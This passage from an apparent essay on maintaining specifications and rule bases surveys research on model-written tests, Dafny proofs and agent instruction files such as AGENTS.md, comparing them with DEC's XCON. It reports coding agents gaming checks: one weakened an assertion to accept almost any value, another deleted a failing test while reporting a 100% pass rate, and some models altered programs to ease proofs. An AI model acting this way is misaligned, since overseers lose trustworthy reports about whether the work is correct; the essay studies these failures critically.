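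Models that write new tests tend to make the opposite mistake. A developer whose new test fails will investigate both the test and the program. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), model-based tools treat the program as correct and repair or discard the test. In the study, tools given faulty program changes wrote tests that required the faulty behavior for between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults. Those tests will fail if somebody later fixes the faults.

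Task checks carry the same risk. If agents now get a voucher fare whenever they book a "Refundable" ticket, a model updating the check may treat the voucher as the expected result. The new check would then match the site but be wrong for the user.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) gives examples of what can happen when a system tries only to make tests pass. Over 126 days, several cooperating agents wrote and repaired tests for the screens of a large business application. They got seven of ten groups of tests to pass, after an average of 4.4 rounds of repair. In one case, an agent replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that accepted almost any value except zero. In another, an agent deleted a test it couldn't repair, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate.

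Lee's explanation is that the agents lacked information about what the tests were meant to establish. The study is a single case by one researcher, on a prototype that often failed to produce any test, so it is weak evidence of how often better systems cheat. Chen and colleagues found that only about 2% of repairs in a sample had weakened the test. They identified these by comparing each repair with the developers' own, which a maintainer facing a new change doesn't have. Lee's recommendation that a person approve every deletion and every change to a test's expected results therefore seems sensible.

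### Work on formal specifications

Researchers have also used language models with Dafny, a programming language in which people write a formal specification beside the program and software tries to prove that the two agree. A Dafny specification is closer to temporal logic than a Java test is, but in the following examples the researchers relied on something they already trusted.

- **The specification:** *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) assumes that the specification is correct and uses a model to repair the program.
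- **The specification and the program:** *DafnyPro* (2026) lets a model add only the hints that the proof needs. It then removes the hints and confirms that the program is otherwise unchanged, because models in earlier systems sometimes altered the program to make the proof easier.
- **A set of test cases:** In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a model writes the specification itself, and the researchers use test cases to check it.

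The last of these is the closest to repairing a stale specification. Someone could list a few bookings that should pass and a few that should fail, and let a model revise the formula until it sorted them correctly. Verification would then be mostly automatic. But people would have to choose the examples again whenever the airline changed its terms, because a booking that passed last year might now need to fail.

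Easy editing can also make verification harder. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) tested what models do when a program's behaviour changes. On average, they discarded 8.8 tests that had been valid before the change and wrote 9.7 new ones. The study treats two tests as the same if they run the same lines of code, which probably exaggerates the turnover. Still, a reviewer who expected one or two edits might have to read 18. A specification that a model maintained this way could have a churn rate far above XCON's even with very little drift.

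### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It might specify where the main folders are, which command runs the tests and which parts of the program must not depend on each other. These files are in ordinary English, and nothing enforces most of their instructions, so they are evidence about upkeep but not about formal notation. They are useful here because their maintainers nearly always have a capable model available to edit them.

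Developers often change these files. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 files and found that developers had changed between 59% and 67% of them after creating them, depending on the agent. The typical gap between changes was one to three days. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no clear pattern in the timing, but it also found that most changes adjust or refine the instructions.

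Developers add many more instructions to CLAUDE.md files than they remove. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects and found that the average file more than tripled in length over its life. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared when somebody cut at least three-quarters of a file at once. In 52 files that Chakrabarti tracked through such a cut, growth resumed faster than before. XCON also outgrew its first rewrite within six months.

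Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction and are then afraid to delete it. Removing one instruction to see what happens isn't a reliable test, because another instruction may cover the same need until somebody deletes that one too. The typical file has 39 instructions, and testing every combination would take about 550 billion trials. Somebody who knows the reason for an instruction only has to check whether it still applies, but fewer than 1% of the instructions included a reason. DEC's developers had similar trouble with XCON rules whose purpose they no longer knew.

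In an experiment, Chakrabarti had models maintain lists of instructions for another model that had to satisfy hidden requirements. After 51 rounds, the lists were about three times as long as necessary. When the maintaining models could leave themselves comments about why they had added each instruction, the lists were only 1.4% longer than necessary and satisfied the same share of the requirements. That share was just 44%, and the tasks were artificial, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to real projects.

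Better models alone didn't solve the problem. In a shorter version without comments, lists maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5 grew to 1.7 times the reference length, while those maintained by the stronger Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 grew to 3.1 and 6.7 times. Comments shortened the lists for all three models and helped Opus 5 most.

### How often the files contradict the code

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 statements about where a file or folder is. They estimate that only about 2.2% were wrong, and slightly more than half of those had been wrong from the start. (An earlier study they cite found outdated references in 23% of 356 projects, but it counted projects with at least one such reference, and looked for names in the code rather than locations.)

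They also followed statements that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. About 1% went stale per month. People or their agents corrected 61% of the stale ones, mostly in the same change that moved the file. The other 39% were still there when the study ended, typically two months after they became wrong.

A model could have corrected any of those statements in seconds. Most likely, nobody asked one to because nobody noticed the errors. Whoever moved the file had the best chance of noticing them, and if that person forgot about the instructions, nothing prompted anyone else to check them.

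Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less accurate. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were untrue when written, and nearly all of these stayed untrue. One barred agents from using a library because the team was removing it. The program used that library in 132 places when the rule was written and in 74 when the study ended.

That rule was a sensible instruction even though the code contradicted it. A program can find all 132 contradictions, but it can't determine whether the team should change the code, change the rule or leave both alone for now. A model that changed the rule to match the code would have cancelled the team's plan.

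### Whether the files help

The files may not help agents much even when they are accurate. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without such a file. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance. Files written by models lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, but the difference between the two kinds was statistically significant. Both kinds raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average.

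Chakrabarti cites a more favourable study, in which agents worked faster and produced less text when a project had such a file. Gloaguen and colleagues also used models that are now about a year old. They found that agents generally followed the instructions, which is their most useful finding for upkeep because an agent that follows instructions well will also follow outdated ones.

### How much of DEC's work models could have done

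Language models would have made XCON cheaper to maintain and eased DEC's shortage of trained staff. A model could also have read thousands of rules before changing one, which might have caught edits to one rule that would disable another. Nobody has tested this on a rule base like XCON's.

Even if models had done all the work of the five rule maintainers, DEC's original group would still have had seven people. Models could probably have saved the three data collectors some time by drafting database entries from engineering documents. They would have been less help to the process staff, who depended on other departments for information.

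The plant manager's complaint in July 1980 about the parts XCON added to incomplete orders shows a limit on how much language models can help with upkeep. The rules did what McDermott intended, so a model checking them against his intentions would have found nothing to fix. After the manager explained the problem, DEC needed about 50 new rules, which a current model could probably draft in an afternoon.
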